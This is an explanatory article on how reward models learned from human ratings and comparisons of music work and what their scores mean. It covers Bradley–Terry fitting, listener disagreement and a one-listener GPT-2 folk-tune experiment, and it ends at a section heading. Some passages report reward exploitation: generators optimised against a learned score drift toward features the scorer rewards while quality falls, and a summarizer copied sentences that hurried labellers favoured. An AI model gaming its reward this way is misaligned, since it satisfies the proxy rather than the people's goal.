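# What a score learned from human ratings of music represents

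## Ratings, comparisons and the score learned from them

A music reward model is a program that gives a recording a single number, its score. The score should be higher for recordings that people would judge to be better. Researchers build one by collecting human judgements of music, mostly of clips from text-to-music generators (systems that turn a written prompt into audio), and training a neural network to reproduce them. The network can then score millions of clips that nobody has listened to. This method is standard for language models but still fairly new for audio. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 500 papers for *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* and found only 30 that applied learning from preferences to audio of any kind.

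Suppose such a model gives clip A a score of 0.4 and clip B a score of −0.2. A has more of something, which could be melody, clean sound, closeness to the prompt or loudness, but the two scores don't show which. It also isn't obvious whether 0.4 is good, whether −0.2 is bad, or whether a gap of 0.6 is large. The size of the gap has an exact meaning, but the other questions are harder to answer.

### Two ways of asking listeners

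An absolute rating is a judgement of one clip on a fixed scale. MusicEval, a typical dataset of such ratings, contains 2,748 clips from 31 generators, and each clip has five expert ratings from 1 to 5. Zhu, Chen and Li (2026) trained a scorer on this dataset in *MuQ-Eval*. Each training example pairs a clip with its mean opinion score (MOS), the average of its ratings.

The weak point of ratings is the scale, because one listener's 4 is another listener's 3. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that use of the scale also drifts from one session to the next, which adds noise to a model trained on the ratings. The question is often vague too. *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (Tjandra, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the bare instruction to rate quality from 1 to 5, because it leaves raters to decide whether quality means good production or music they like.

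In a pairwise comparison, the listener hears two clips, usually made from the same prompt, and picks the better one instead of rating each on a scale. Broukhim and colleagues report that annotators agree more on comparisons than on ratings. The usual explanation is that people who rate clips one at a time compare them with earlier clips anyway. Agreement is still far from complete. In *CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged 500 pairs a second time, and the new choices matched the original musicality labels 75.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

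Comparisons also lose information, because a bare choice does not record how much better the winner was or whether both clips were bad. Some platforms let voters call a tie or reject both clips, and researchers treat those votes differently. Ma and colleagues dropped them, along with failed generations, from the logs of Music Arena, a public voting site, which left 1,340 usable pairs out of 2,800. Kim and colleagues kept the ties and counted each as half a win for each side.

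Researchers can convert ratings into comparisons after collecting them. Kim and colleagues paired expert-rated songs at random and kept only the pairs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point, which removed the close calls. Broukhim and colleagues regard pairs made this way as a weaker signal than direct comparisons. Comparisons can't be converted into ratings, because no number of them shows whether anyone would have given the winning song a 4.

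### From comparisons to a score

Nearly every model that learns from comparisons relies on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each clip has a score s, and the chance that a listener picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. The gap of 0.6 between clips A and B gives σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65, so the model predicts that A wins about 65% of the time. A gap of 2 would give 88%.

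To find the scores, the training procedure assigns a penalty, or loss, to each human comparison:

loss = −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on language models, gives the same loss as a single line of code. With the scores above, the loss is 0.44 if the listener picks A and 1.04 if the listener picks B. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss, so each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, and the push is stronger when the scores made that result less likely. If A beats B in 65 comparisons out of 100, the loss on that pair is smallest when the gap between their scores is log(65/35), or about 0.62. If A wins every time, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so the scores keep moving apart for as long as training continues.

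The gap between two clips' scores measures how reliably listeners choose one over the other, not how much better they find it. Listeners might always choose a recording with a faint click removed over the original, which would produce an enormous gap even though none of them cares much about the click. If half the listeners love a change and the other half hate it, the gap is zero.

Kim and colleagues checked the predicted percentages on 2,035 pairs that they had kept out of training. Among pairs whose scores differed by around 0.64, the model predicted that the higher-scoring clip would win 65.5% of the time, and it won 64%. The predictions were less accurate elsewhere. When the scores differed by about 0.33, the higher-scoring clip won 66% of the time, compared with a predicted 58%. With about 200 pairs in each group, a few points of that difference could be chance. Still, the percentages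 are best treated as approximate and as applying to pairs similar to those in the test.

Adding 100 to every score leaves each difference s(A) − s(B) unchanged, so every predicted probability and every loss also stays the same. The data therefore cannot determine where zero should be, and zero has no meaning of its own. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, shifts all the scores so that the answers written by its human labellers average 0, though any other reference point would have worked. Kim and colleagues do not set a reference point. On their scale, 20 clips of human-made music average −0.18 and silence gets −1.05, so a clip at −0.2 would be an ordinary piece of music.

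When every comparison is between two clips made from the same prompt, a constant added to the scores of all clips from that prompt also cancels. Adding 5 to the score of every jazz clip and subtracting 5 from the score of every metal clip would not change the loss. If a model scores a jazz clip above a metal clip, that ordering comes from how the network generalises, because no listener compared clips from different prompts.

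The standard loss for learning from ratings is the squared error, (s(A) − y)², where y is the rating, and the prediction that minimises it is the average rating. Unlike with comparisons, adding a constant to every score makes the predictions wrong and the loss larger. A score of 3.8 from the scorer that Zhu and colleagues trained means that the MusicEval experts would have given the clip about 3.8 on average. The score is therefore tied to the experts' rating scale, though they may have used that scale inconsistently.

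Ma and colleagues trained one model on both pairwise comparisons and ratings. For comparisons, they used the Bradley–Terry loss. For ratings, they mapped the score s to the range from 1 to 5 with the formula 2 tanh(as + b) + 3, then took the squared error between the result and the human rating. The constants a and b start at 0.2 and 0, so a score of 0 initially corresponds to 3, the middle of the rating scale.

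### A small head on a frozen encoder

A few thousand judgements are far too few to train a network to represent music from scratch. Researchers start with an audio encoder, a network already trained on a large body of recordings to convert a clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. They freeze the encoder, leaving its parameters unchanged, and train only a small network, the head, to turn the embedding into a score. Kim and colleagues join the outputs of two encoders, CLAP (trained to match audio with text) and MERT (trained on music alone), into 2,048 numbers. Their head has about 2.8 million parameters and trains in minutes on one ordinary graphics card.

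Two clips with the same embedding get the same score, even if listeners strongly prefer one of them. The score cannot reflect anything the encoder discards, because the human judgements are used only after encoding.

A learned score can reward loudness only if the embeddings it uses encode loudness. In *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings*, Martel, Hennessy-Priest and Cho (2026) trained small networks to predict the loudness of audio from its frozen embeddings. With CLAP embeddings of recorded speech, even a linear formula accounted for 92% of the variation in loudness. With MERT it accounted for none, because MERT normalises the volume away in its early layers. A head on MERT alone therefore cannot learn to reward volume as such, even from raters who do, but a head that also uses CLAP embeddings can.

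Information can also be lost before the audio reaches the encoder. Tjandra and colleagues ask their raters to consider, among other things, the spatial quality of a recording, but their model receives the audio in mono at 16,000 samples a second, which removes the stereo image and everything above 8,000 hertz. Encoders also differ in how well they capture longer-range features. *Do Foundational Audio Encoders Understand Music Structure?* (2025) compares how well several encoders' features reveal where the sections of a song begin and end, and finds that encoders trained to fill in masked passages of music do particularly well.

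When a learned score doesn't respond to a change in the music, the cause is harder to trace. Zhu and colleagues deliberately damaged good clips and counted how often the score fell, using a model variant whose encoder they had lightly adapted. Heavy noise lowered the score in 99% of cases, but a severe pitch shift lowered it in only 51%, about the rate expected by chance. They attribute the insensitivity to pitch to the encoder's original training. However, the encoder may preserve pitch information that the head doesn't use, or a cleanly transposed clip may sound no worse to listeners.

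### Checking a score against listeners

Pairwise accuracy, one of two common measures of success in the field, is the share of human comparisons in which the clip that people chose has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. *MuseCritic* (2026) reports this figure for seven scorers on Music Arena votes. A general-purpose audio-language model reaches 54%, and the six specialised scorers reach between 67% and 71%. The specialised scorers are not far below the rate of human agreement in Ma and colleagues' study, where the second round of annotators matched the first only three times in four, though that study used different pairs.

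For ratings, the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation (SRCC), which compares the order of the clips by score with their order by MOS. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal. The scorer of Zhu and colleagues reaches 0.838 on individual clips. Averaging all the clips from each generator before ranking the 31 generators raises this to 0.957, because errors on individual clips largely cancel. A score can therefore be noticeably more reliable for comparing generators than for comparing two clips.

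Both measures count matching orders without showing why the orders match. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

### What designers meant, what raters judged, what the model uses

A score involves three things that can differ from one another. The intended axis is the quality the designers want to measure, such as musicality, meaning how good a clip sounds as music regardless of whether it fits its prompt. The rater criterion is what listeners actually responded to when they chose. The third is the set of audio features the trained model uses to compute the score.

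A loud clip may get an undeservedly high score because the raters heard clips at different volumes and tended to pick the louder one, perhaps without noticing. The raters' criterion then differs from the intended one, and the fault is in the data. A model that rewards loudness has learned its labels correctly. A larger network would learn them even better, and more votes collected in the same way would repeat the error. The fix is to change the listening test, as Tjandra and colleagues did by bringing all clips to the same loudness before anyone rated them.

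In the other history, careful raters heard every clip at matched volume and judged the music. But the better generators in the collection also happened to produce louder files, and the model received the files without volume matching. The model therefore learns to use loudness to predict the labels, and a dull clip scores higher when its volume is raised. The labels are sound, and the fault lies in the model, which has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the labels without being what they measure. New instructions to the raters would not fix this, but randomly varying the volume during training would help, as would an encoder that removes volume differences.

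A model may score loud clips higher because the raters favoured them, or because the better clips in its training data happened to be louder. We can't use accuracy on held-out pairs from the same collection to distinguish these cases from each other or from a model that has learned to judge quality, because the held-out pairs follow the same pattern. Separating them requires both the model and listeners to judge pairs that break the pattern, such as the same clip at two volumes.

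Both kinds of gap occur in practice. Lambert lists the annotator's psychology and culture, the interface and the framing of the question among the influences combined in a single preference score, and all of these can make the rater criterion differ from the intended axis. On the model's side, *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) describes a music scorer that ranked pop above jazz in 62% of pairs, while listeners comparing the same pairs chose the pop clip 46% of the time.

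### What people do with the scores

How much such a gap matters depends on how the score is used. To rank generators, researchers average the scores of many clips, which reduces random error but not a bias towards, say, loud output. To filter data, they discard recordings that score below a cutoff. Because the zero point of a Bradley–Terry scale is arbitrary, Kim and colleagues advise setting the cutoff against a sample of music that the user already trusts.

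Choosing among samples is a less demanding use of the score, because only the ranking of clips for the same prompt matters. Ma and colleagues generated ten clips for each of 2,183 prompts and used their model to pick the best one, a procedure known as best-of-N.

Training a generator is the most demanding use of a learned score. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes the usual method, which adjusts the generator to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. *VIBE* (2026), a system that composes background music for video, uses the scorer of Ma and colleagues to reward its text-to-music model for musicality and for fit to the prompt. A generator trained this way moves towards whatever the scoring model's features reward, including sounds unlike any that the raters heard, and its score can keep rising while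 the music gets worse.

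## What a single score recovers when listeners disagree

The training procedure pools every listener's choices into one set of scores. If all listeners had the same taste and sometimes made mistakes, pooling would average out the mistakes. But a metal fan and a jazz fan who pick different clips do so because their tastes differ, and each clip still gets only one score.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the model. The listener's identity is the obvious example, because a music reward model receives the audio, and often the prompt, but no information about who was listening. The term also covers the listener's criterion, circumstances such as the day of the week, and inconsistency.

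Changing only the criterion listeners use can change many labels. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), crowd workers compared 2,520 pairs of generated clips, choosing one clip for fidelity (how good the sound is) and one for musicality. The two choices matched in only 61% of pairs. If the workers had been asked only which clip was better, the label on many of the other pairs would have depended on which quality they had in mind.

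The utility u(A, z) is how much a listener in context z likes clip A. The listener picks A over B if u(A, z) is larger than u(B, z). The share of choices that go to A is an average over all the contexts in the data. The model learns a score s(A) that does not depend on z, so it has to combine the contexts somehow.

### The fit matches average win rates

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that Bradley–Terry scores rank clips by Borda count if listeners compare every pair of clips equally often, the supply of comparisons is unlimited, and the model can give each clip any score. A clip's Borda count is the chance that a random listener prefers it to a random clip from the collection. The name comes from an equivalent voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the 18th century, in which a candidate gets one point from each ballot for every rival ranked lower.

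The proof starts from the loss. A small increase in s(A) changes the average loss on the pair A and B in proportion to σ(s(A) − s(B)) − P(A beats B), which is the predicted win rate minus the real one. At the best fit no small change to s(A) can lower the total loss, so these differences must cancel out over all of A's opponents:

average over opponents X of σ(s(A) − s(X)) = average over opponents X of P(A beats X).

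The fit therefore gets each clip's average win rate right, even if it gets every individual pair wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument that the scores also rank clips by average win rate. If each clip is counted as tying with itself, all clips face the same opponents. The fitted average win rate is then the same increasing function of score for every clip, so a clip with a higher average win rate must have a higher score.

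Halpern and colleagues trace the balance condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently. Those early authors assumed that the comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry formula, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to people who disagree.

Real music data meets the theorem's conditions only roughly. Each clip faces a few opponents, usually from the same prompt, and some clips get weaker opponents than others. A clip's average win rate is then a less reliable guide to its score, because beating a weak clip raises the score less than beating a strong one.

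### Three clips and two kinds of listener

Take a metal track A, a well-made pop song B and a weaker pop song C. Suppose 60% of listeners rank them A, B, C and the other 40%, who can't stand metal, rank them B, C, A.

A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, so if researchers compare only those two, A scores higher by log(60/40), or about 0.41. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are C = 0, A = 1.24 and B = 1.55, so B ranks first even though the listeners' preferences are the same.

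| Pair | Listeners who prefer the first clip | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, and the first has the wrong winner. The scores imply that 58% of listeners prefer B to A, but only 40% do. The predicted averages are right, with A winning 60% of its comparisons and B winning 70%. B has the higher average, and so the higher score, because everyone prefers B to C.

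The scores also depend on how often listeners hear each pair. If they hear A against B exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B get equal scores. If they hear that pair even more often, A scores higher than B.

Near-duplicates have a similar effect. Halpern and colleagues consider them especially likely in generated material, since a generator tends to produce many versions of the same thing. Suppose the collection contains four almost identical takes of A, and listeners split evenly when they compare one take with another. If all pairs are equally common, each take of A wins 54% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so A is ahead again. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to items with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two clips must be to count as neighbours.

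Some teams that train language models collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which can change the winner. In this example, A would beat both B and C, and B would beat C, so A would rank first.

Now suppose the same listeners rate the clips from 1 to 10. The majority gives A 7, B 6 and C 2, and the minority gives A 2, B 9 and C 5. The average ratings are 5.0 for A, 7.2 for B and 3.2 for C. A model trained on these averages puts B above A whether or not anyone has heard C.

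The mix of listeners matters under every method, but to different degrees. When only A and B are compared, A leads if more than half of the voters are metal fans. When all three pairs are compared equally often, A leads only if metal fans are more than two thirds of the voters, and with these ratings they must be more than seven eighths. A's score of 1.24 therefore describes how A does against a particular set of clips with a particular group of voters.

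### When the order agrees with average liking

Many people would read a score as how much listeners like a clip on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give conditions under which the score at least ranks clips in the same order as their average utility. The conditions concern how far each listener's utility for a clip deviates from the clip's average. These deviations must have the same distribution for every clip and be independent from one clip to the next. The difference between two clips' deviations must also be spread around zero, so that a slightly better clip wins slightly more than half the time. Ordinary normally distributed noise satisfies these conditions.

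These conditions fit careless or inconsistent raters well but are less plausible when raters differ in taste. Opinions of a metal track probably vary more than opinions of a quiet piano piece, which violates the requirement of equal distributions. A listener who dislikes one metal track will often dislike the next, which violates independence.

When the conditions fail, the order can be wrong even if most people prefer the clip with the higher average value in every pair. In one of their examples, 60% of people value clip A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and most people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, but the fit puts B first.

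The same paper also shows that a clip's Borda count equals its average percentile in the listeners' personal rankings, which helps explain this. The percentile depends on where each listener ranks the clip, but not on how much more they value it than the next one. The 60% who value A at 10 would still rank it first if they valued it at 4.

No fitting method can fully recover the strength of listeners' preferences from votes alone. Suppose half of all listeners like a new mix 3 points more than the old one, and the other half like it 1 point less. In a second population, half like the new mix 1 point more and half like it 3 points less. The average change is +1 in the first population and −1 in the second, but both produce a 50–50 vote. An algorithm that receives only the votes must give the same estimate of the average change for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one.

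In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much average utility can be lost in the worst case when users disagree. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1 and each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry rule, with a constant β that sets how reliably the user picks the better item. At β = 5, a user who values one item at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. If each user makes one comparison and there are many items, no method can guarantee an item with more than about 40% of the best available average utility. For the item with the top pooled Bradley–Terry score, the guarantee they prove is about 16%. The bad cases involve a small group that loves one item and a large group that mildly prefers everything else, because a vote counts the same however strongly the user feels.

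These are worst cases, and ordinary music data may be far from them. The direction of the error is easier to predict. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule favours broadly acceptable items over divisive ones, and that critics have long said it rewards blandness.

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators who disagree about coffee. One likes it iced, the other likes it hot, and the data doesn't record who made which choice. A model trained on the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither enjoys. Similarly, when one simulated annotator liked short sentences and another liked long ones, a model trained on their pooled choices produced many medium-length sentences. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the trained model produced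 both.

### Which preferences one score can represent

The theorem gives the order of the scores but does not show when the scores can also reproduce the percentages. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start with the table of pairwise percentages and ask when any set of Bradley–Terry scores could have produced it.

For a single score to fit how listeners split, each clip must have a positive number h such that the odds of A over B equal h(A)/h(B) for every pair they compare. The odds are the share who prefer A divided by the share who prefer B, and a clip's score is log h. Under this condition, odds multiply along a chain. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the odds are 2.33 each time. The odds of A over C must then be 5.44, so 84% must prefer A to C. If the real figure is 75%, no scores can fit all three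 pairs.

The metal example fails this test. The odds of B over C are infinite, so the odds of A over C should be infinite too, but they are only 1.5. Majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of listeners rank the clips A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. If all pairs are equally common, the fit gives the three clips identical scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

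Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees a good fit, in which the winning and losing items for each prompt are drawn independently from two different sources. An item's score is then the log of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Pairs in which someone made the winner by editing the loser break this independence. A dataset that pairs clean recordings with deliberately damaged copies would be suspect for the same reason.

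When no scores fit the real preferences exactly, training finds the nearest set of percentages that some scores could produce. The mismatch is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between real and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. Extra comparisons of A with B therefore changed the winner in the metal example, because they made errors on that pair add more to the loss.

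More data does not remove the mismatch. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained one model on each of two sets of preferences. The sets had the same best-fitting scores, but only one obeyed the Bradley–Terry formula. With 131,072 comparisons, both models came close to those scores. Their predicted percentages were off by an average of 2.8 points for the preferences that obeyed the formula and 6.6 points for the others.

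So far, each clip could take any score independently of the others. In a music reward model all clips share one head, so changing one clip's score also changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with a linear head on fixed embeddings, the trained model can rank one item above another even when every annotator prefers the other. The head uses the same weights for all comparisons, so a few frequent or extreme ones can determine those weights and leave the unanimous pair in the wrong order. Later work extends the result to richer models. These results prove only that such cases exist, and how often they arise with real music embeddings is an open question.

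### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that admits to the disagreement. Their method, distributional preference learning, outputs a range of possible scores for each item. In one version the network gives each clip a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, and the chance of a win becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(τ(A)² + τ(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ. A second version gives each clip a probability for each of ten score levels. Both versions train on ordinary comparisons, and neither needs to know who the listeners were.

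A wide spread can be detected from the win rates because it makes a clip's results depend less on its opponent. The metal track, A, beats B and C equally often, even though everyone prefers B to C. The first version can match all three percentages almost exactly. This requires narrow spreads for B and C, with B centred slightly higher, and a far wider spread for A, centred above both.

That solution correctly identifies A as the clip people disagree about, but it gives A a higher mean than B, even though A's average rating is 5.0 and B's is 7.2. The spread is useful information about disagreement, but the mean still doesn't show which clip people like more on average.

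A wide spread remains even with unlimited comparisons, because it reflects choices that vary for reasons the input doesn't contain. The reasons could be taste, a different reading of the question or carelessness, and the model's output doesn't show which. Someone has to listen to the clips with wide spreads and work out why people disagreed.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot answers that annotators had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from differences between the answers' means. In the version with means and standard deviations, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower share for the combined data shows that the method detected the mixture of criteria without labels for them. The test was somewhat artificial because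 the prompts in the original data revealed the criterion, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons under the opposite criterion.

They then ranked each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, a cautious rule that penalises disagreement. On 187 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, a standard reward model scored the unsafe one higher 25% of the time. The ten-level version with the cautious rule did so 13% of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This caution makes sense for dangerous advice, but in music it would lower the score of anything that a sizeable group dislikes, including metal, and push a generator further towards inoffensive music.

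The spreads also don't show whether the same people dislike different clips. Suppose half the audience hates each song on a two-song playlist. The predicted spreads are the same whether one half hates both songs or each half hates a different one, but everyone gets a song they like only in the second case. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* for tasks that unfold over several steps, and accept that it matters less when a model judges one output at a time. They instead learn a set of reward functions intended to include one that suits each group.

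Knowing which choices came from the same person helps a great deal. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to work out the mix of tastes in a population, while one is not. Dumoulin and colleagues separated an iced-coffee drinker from a hot-coffee drinker without knowing who made each choice, but the same approach failed in their larger experiment with sentences.

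### What ratings and comparisons each lose

Unlike votes, ratings record how strongly listeners prefer one clip to another, but listeners use the scale differently, which can distort the averages. If every listener rates every clip, a harsh listener lowers all the averages equally and doesn't change their order. If different listeners rate different clips, the clips rated by harsh listeners look worse than they are.

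Differences in how widely people spread their ratings are a bigger problem. In the metal example, B leads because the minority rated it 7 points above A. If those listeners kept the same order but used a narrower part of the scale, giving A 5, B 6 and C 5.5, the averages would be 6.2 for A and 6.0 for B, and A would win. We can't tell from the ratings whether the wide gap meant that these listeners hate metal or only that they like to use the ends of the scale.

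The other clips in the test also influence the ratings. Listeners tend to spread their answers over the whole scale, whatever range of quality they hear, which researchers call range-equalising bias. A decent home recording might get 4 out of 5 among broken generator outputs and 2 out of 5 among studio releases. Merging the two tests gives the model contradictory labels for the same level of quality. For the same reason, a new test made up entirely of strong clips will understate how good they are. Playing the same few reference clips in every test at least makes the shift visible.

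Asking listeners to choose between two clips avoids most of these problems. A choice by a listener who never rates anything above 3 counts the same as a choice by one who often gives 5s, and a slow drift in standards affects both clips in a pair. Response times could restore some of the missing information about the strength of preferences, since Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that the time people take to choose reflects how strongly they feel.

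The choice of other clips therefore affects both methods, but at different stages. It changes ratings while people are listening, and the researcher can't undo that afterwards. With comparisons, the percentage who prefer A to B can be valid, and the other clips distort the result only when the fit combines that percentage with those for other pairs. A researcher who has kept the raw votes can reweight them or drop some clips and fit again.

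Voters can also manipulate the result in either format. With ratings, they can exaggerate by giving a rival clip a score of 1. With comparisons, the metal fans in the example could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would then fall from 70% to 40%, and A would rank first with 60%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people who vote publicly on their favourite generator might.

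### Is a population's preference a well-defined target?

Kim and colleagues accept that music preference is subjective but argue that comparisons still allow a well-defined score, because pairwise modelling captures preference as "a population-level probability rather than an absolute quality".

The probability is still well defined when listeners disagree, because it measures their disagreement. Whether 60% of a site's visitors prefer A to B is a factual question, even if there is no such thing as objective musical quality, and more votes give a more precise answer.

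Replacing percentages for pairs of clips with a score for each clip can lose information. A hundred clips form 4,950 pairs, each with its own percentage, but a hundred Bradley–Terry scores have only 99 independent differences. The scores can reproduce all the percentages only if the odds multiply as Pukdee and colleagues require, and there is no reason to expect that when listeners have different tastes.

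Kim and colleagues' calibration check is only partly reassuring, because errors for individual pairs can cancel out in its averages. They grouped pairs by the size of the score gap and compared each group's average prediction with its actual win rate. In the metal example, the gaps between A and C and between B and C are 1.24 and 1.55, close enough to fall into the same group. The average prediction for those two pairs is 80%, which matches their average win rate, but the individual win rates are 60% and 100%.

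A narrower version of the defence works. If the listeners and the collection of clips are fixed, and every clip's opponents are drawn from that collection in the same way, then the chance that a random listener prefers a given clip to a random opponent is a fact about those listeners and clips. The order of freely fitted Bradley–Terry scores estimates the order of those chances. The chance is 60% for the metal track and 70% for the pop song. If C is removed from the collection, the figures become 60% and 40%. Both pairs of figures are correct, but for different collections, so anyone who publishes such a score needs to name the listeners and the clips behind it.

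## One listener's comparisons of folk tunes: the GPT-2 experiment of 2019–2020

Between November 2019 and January 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen compared thousands of pairs of computer-generated folk tunes and used the results to train a generator. Branwen's account, *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, reports that three months of work did not improve the music. Because Branwen made every comparison, differences in taste between listeners cannot explain this result, as they might when many people supply the comparisons.

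Branwen also designed the experiment, so nobody could misread the instructions. OpenAI, whose method and code Branwen borrowed, had just had that problem with text summaries. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model that mostly copied whole sentences from Reddit posts, and paid labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts. The researchers preferred the human-written ones. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that the labellers favoured the copied summaries because they wanted to work fast and could check for copying very quickly.

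### Folk tunes written as text

ABC notation represents a tune in ordinary text, with letters for notes, numbers for their lengths and a few header lines for the title, metre and key. A language model can therefore write tunes much as it writes sentences, and free software can turn them into sound. In *GPT-2 Folk Music*, Branwen first trained the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on tunes from two online collections. The largest version of this dataset had 205,304 tunes.

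OpenAI's code trains a reward model and then uses it to train the generator, with the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model on choices among four texts, but with two options their loss is the Bradley–Terry loss. After each run, Branwen compared pairs of tunes from it, added the new labels to the old ones and began another round. There were about 23 rounds, and the later ones took up to a day each on two consumer graphics cards.

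### What ten seconds of a tune can show

For each pair of tunes, a small script printed the notation of the first and played about ten seconds of it, 10% faster than normal, then did the same for the second. Branwen pressed a key to choose the first tune, the second or a tie. Branwen could manage at most an hour at a stretch, which produced about 200 ratings. Doing anything else at the same time, even reading, made it impossible to remember the first tune while the second was playing.

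At the script's default tempo, ten seconds covers about six bars of 4/4. The first part of a traditional dance tune usually has eight, so Branwen rarely heard whether the second part suited the first or whether the tune ended properly. Branwen reasoned that a tune with a bad start is unlikely to turn out excellent, and that collecting more ratings mattered more than making each one carefully. This reasoning makes sense for rejecting bad tunes but is less convincing for choosing between two decent ones.

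The reward model, however, processed up to 256 tokens (the short chunks of text that GPT-2 works with), enough for most whole tunes. A tune that won a comparison because of its opening bars therefore counted as a good example from beginning to end. The printed notation makes it harder to tell what criterion Branwen used, since he could see repetition further down the page without hearing it.

The ratings also reflected whether a tune's notation was correct. Early on, the generator kept inserting stray spaces that broke tunes. *GPT-2 Folk Music* says that Branwen wouldn't pick these tunes, even if they would otherwise have sounded good, to avoid encouraging the errors. The errors continued despite hundreds of ratings. ABC notation doesn't need spaces, and deleting them all from the training tunes fixed the problem at once.

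The same software synthesiser played every tune, so differences in recording quality could not influence the listener's choice, as they can in most tests with audio.

A single listener can still be inconsistent. Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021) asked people to judge how similar songs were and repeated the test two weeks later. People agreed with their own earlier answers more than with each other, but their mood affected how consistent they were. Liking may behave differently from similarity, but mood is a hidden context even with one rater. Branwen's script used each tune in only one comparison per batch and never repeated a pair, so there is no estimate of how many choices would have changed on a second hearing. A typical tune therefore had a single win or loss instead of a win rate, and its score depended almost entirely on how the network generalised from other tunes.

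### Most of the labels came from a script

Branwen's hand ratings produced 7,429 labels from slightly fewer pairs, because each tie went into the data as two opposite labels. Automatic checks supplied the other 18,079 of the dataset's 25,508 labels, or 71%.

A tune failed the checks if the software could not turn it into a sound file of reasonable size, or if it contained any of more than a hundred text fragments that Branwen had copied from repetitive output. When one tune in a pair failed, the other won automatically. Branwen meant two failures to count as a tie, but the published script never reaches that instruction and instead makes the second tune the winner. Because the order was random, these labels average out to a tie over many pairs, but each individual label is random. If half the tunes in a batch failed, a third of its automatic labels would come from pairs in which both tunes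 failed.

Branwen later suspected that the automatic labels had trained the reward model to detect errors in the notation instead of musical quality. This is plausible because a model that recognised every broken tune and guessed at random on the hand-rated pairs could match as many as 85% of the labels. Its pairwise accuracy would look excellent, but its scores would not predict which of two playable tunes Branwen preferred.

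### The full-stop rule

For a while, the reward model's scores had almost no effect. OpenAI had written its code for English prose and wanted each continuation to end at a full stop, so the code replaced a sample's score with −1 if it had no full stop in the right place. ABC tunes rarely contain full stops, so nearly every tune scored −1.

Reinforcement learning needs differences between scores. If all the tunes in a batch get the same score, training favors none of them, and only the penalty for straying still has an effect. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (Liu and Tang, 2026) measured the same problem in a newer system that writes ABC tunes to order. In one run, the reward was 1 if a tune met every requirement and 0 otherwise. During the first 50 updates, every tune got the same reward in 55% of the groups, so the model learned nothing about the task from those groups.

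Branwen had overlooked the rule in the OpenAI paper and found it only after wondering how the reward model could be so wrong about music. Removing it required changing one line. It is unclear from the account how many of the 23 rounds came before the fix, but the later rounds failed in a different way.

### Repeated notes and a blind test

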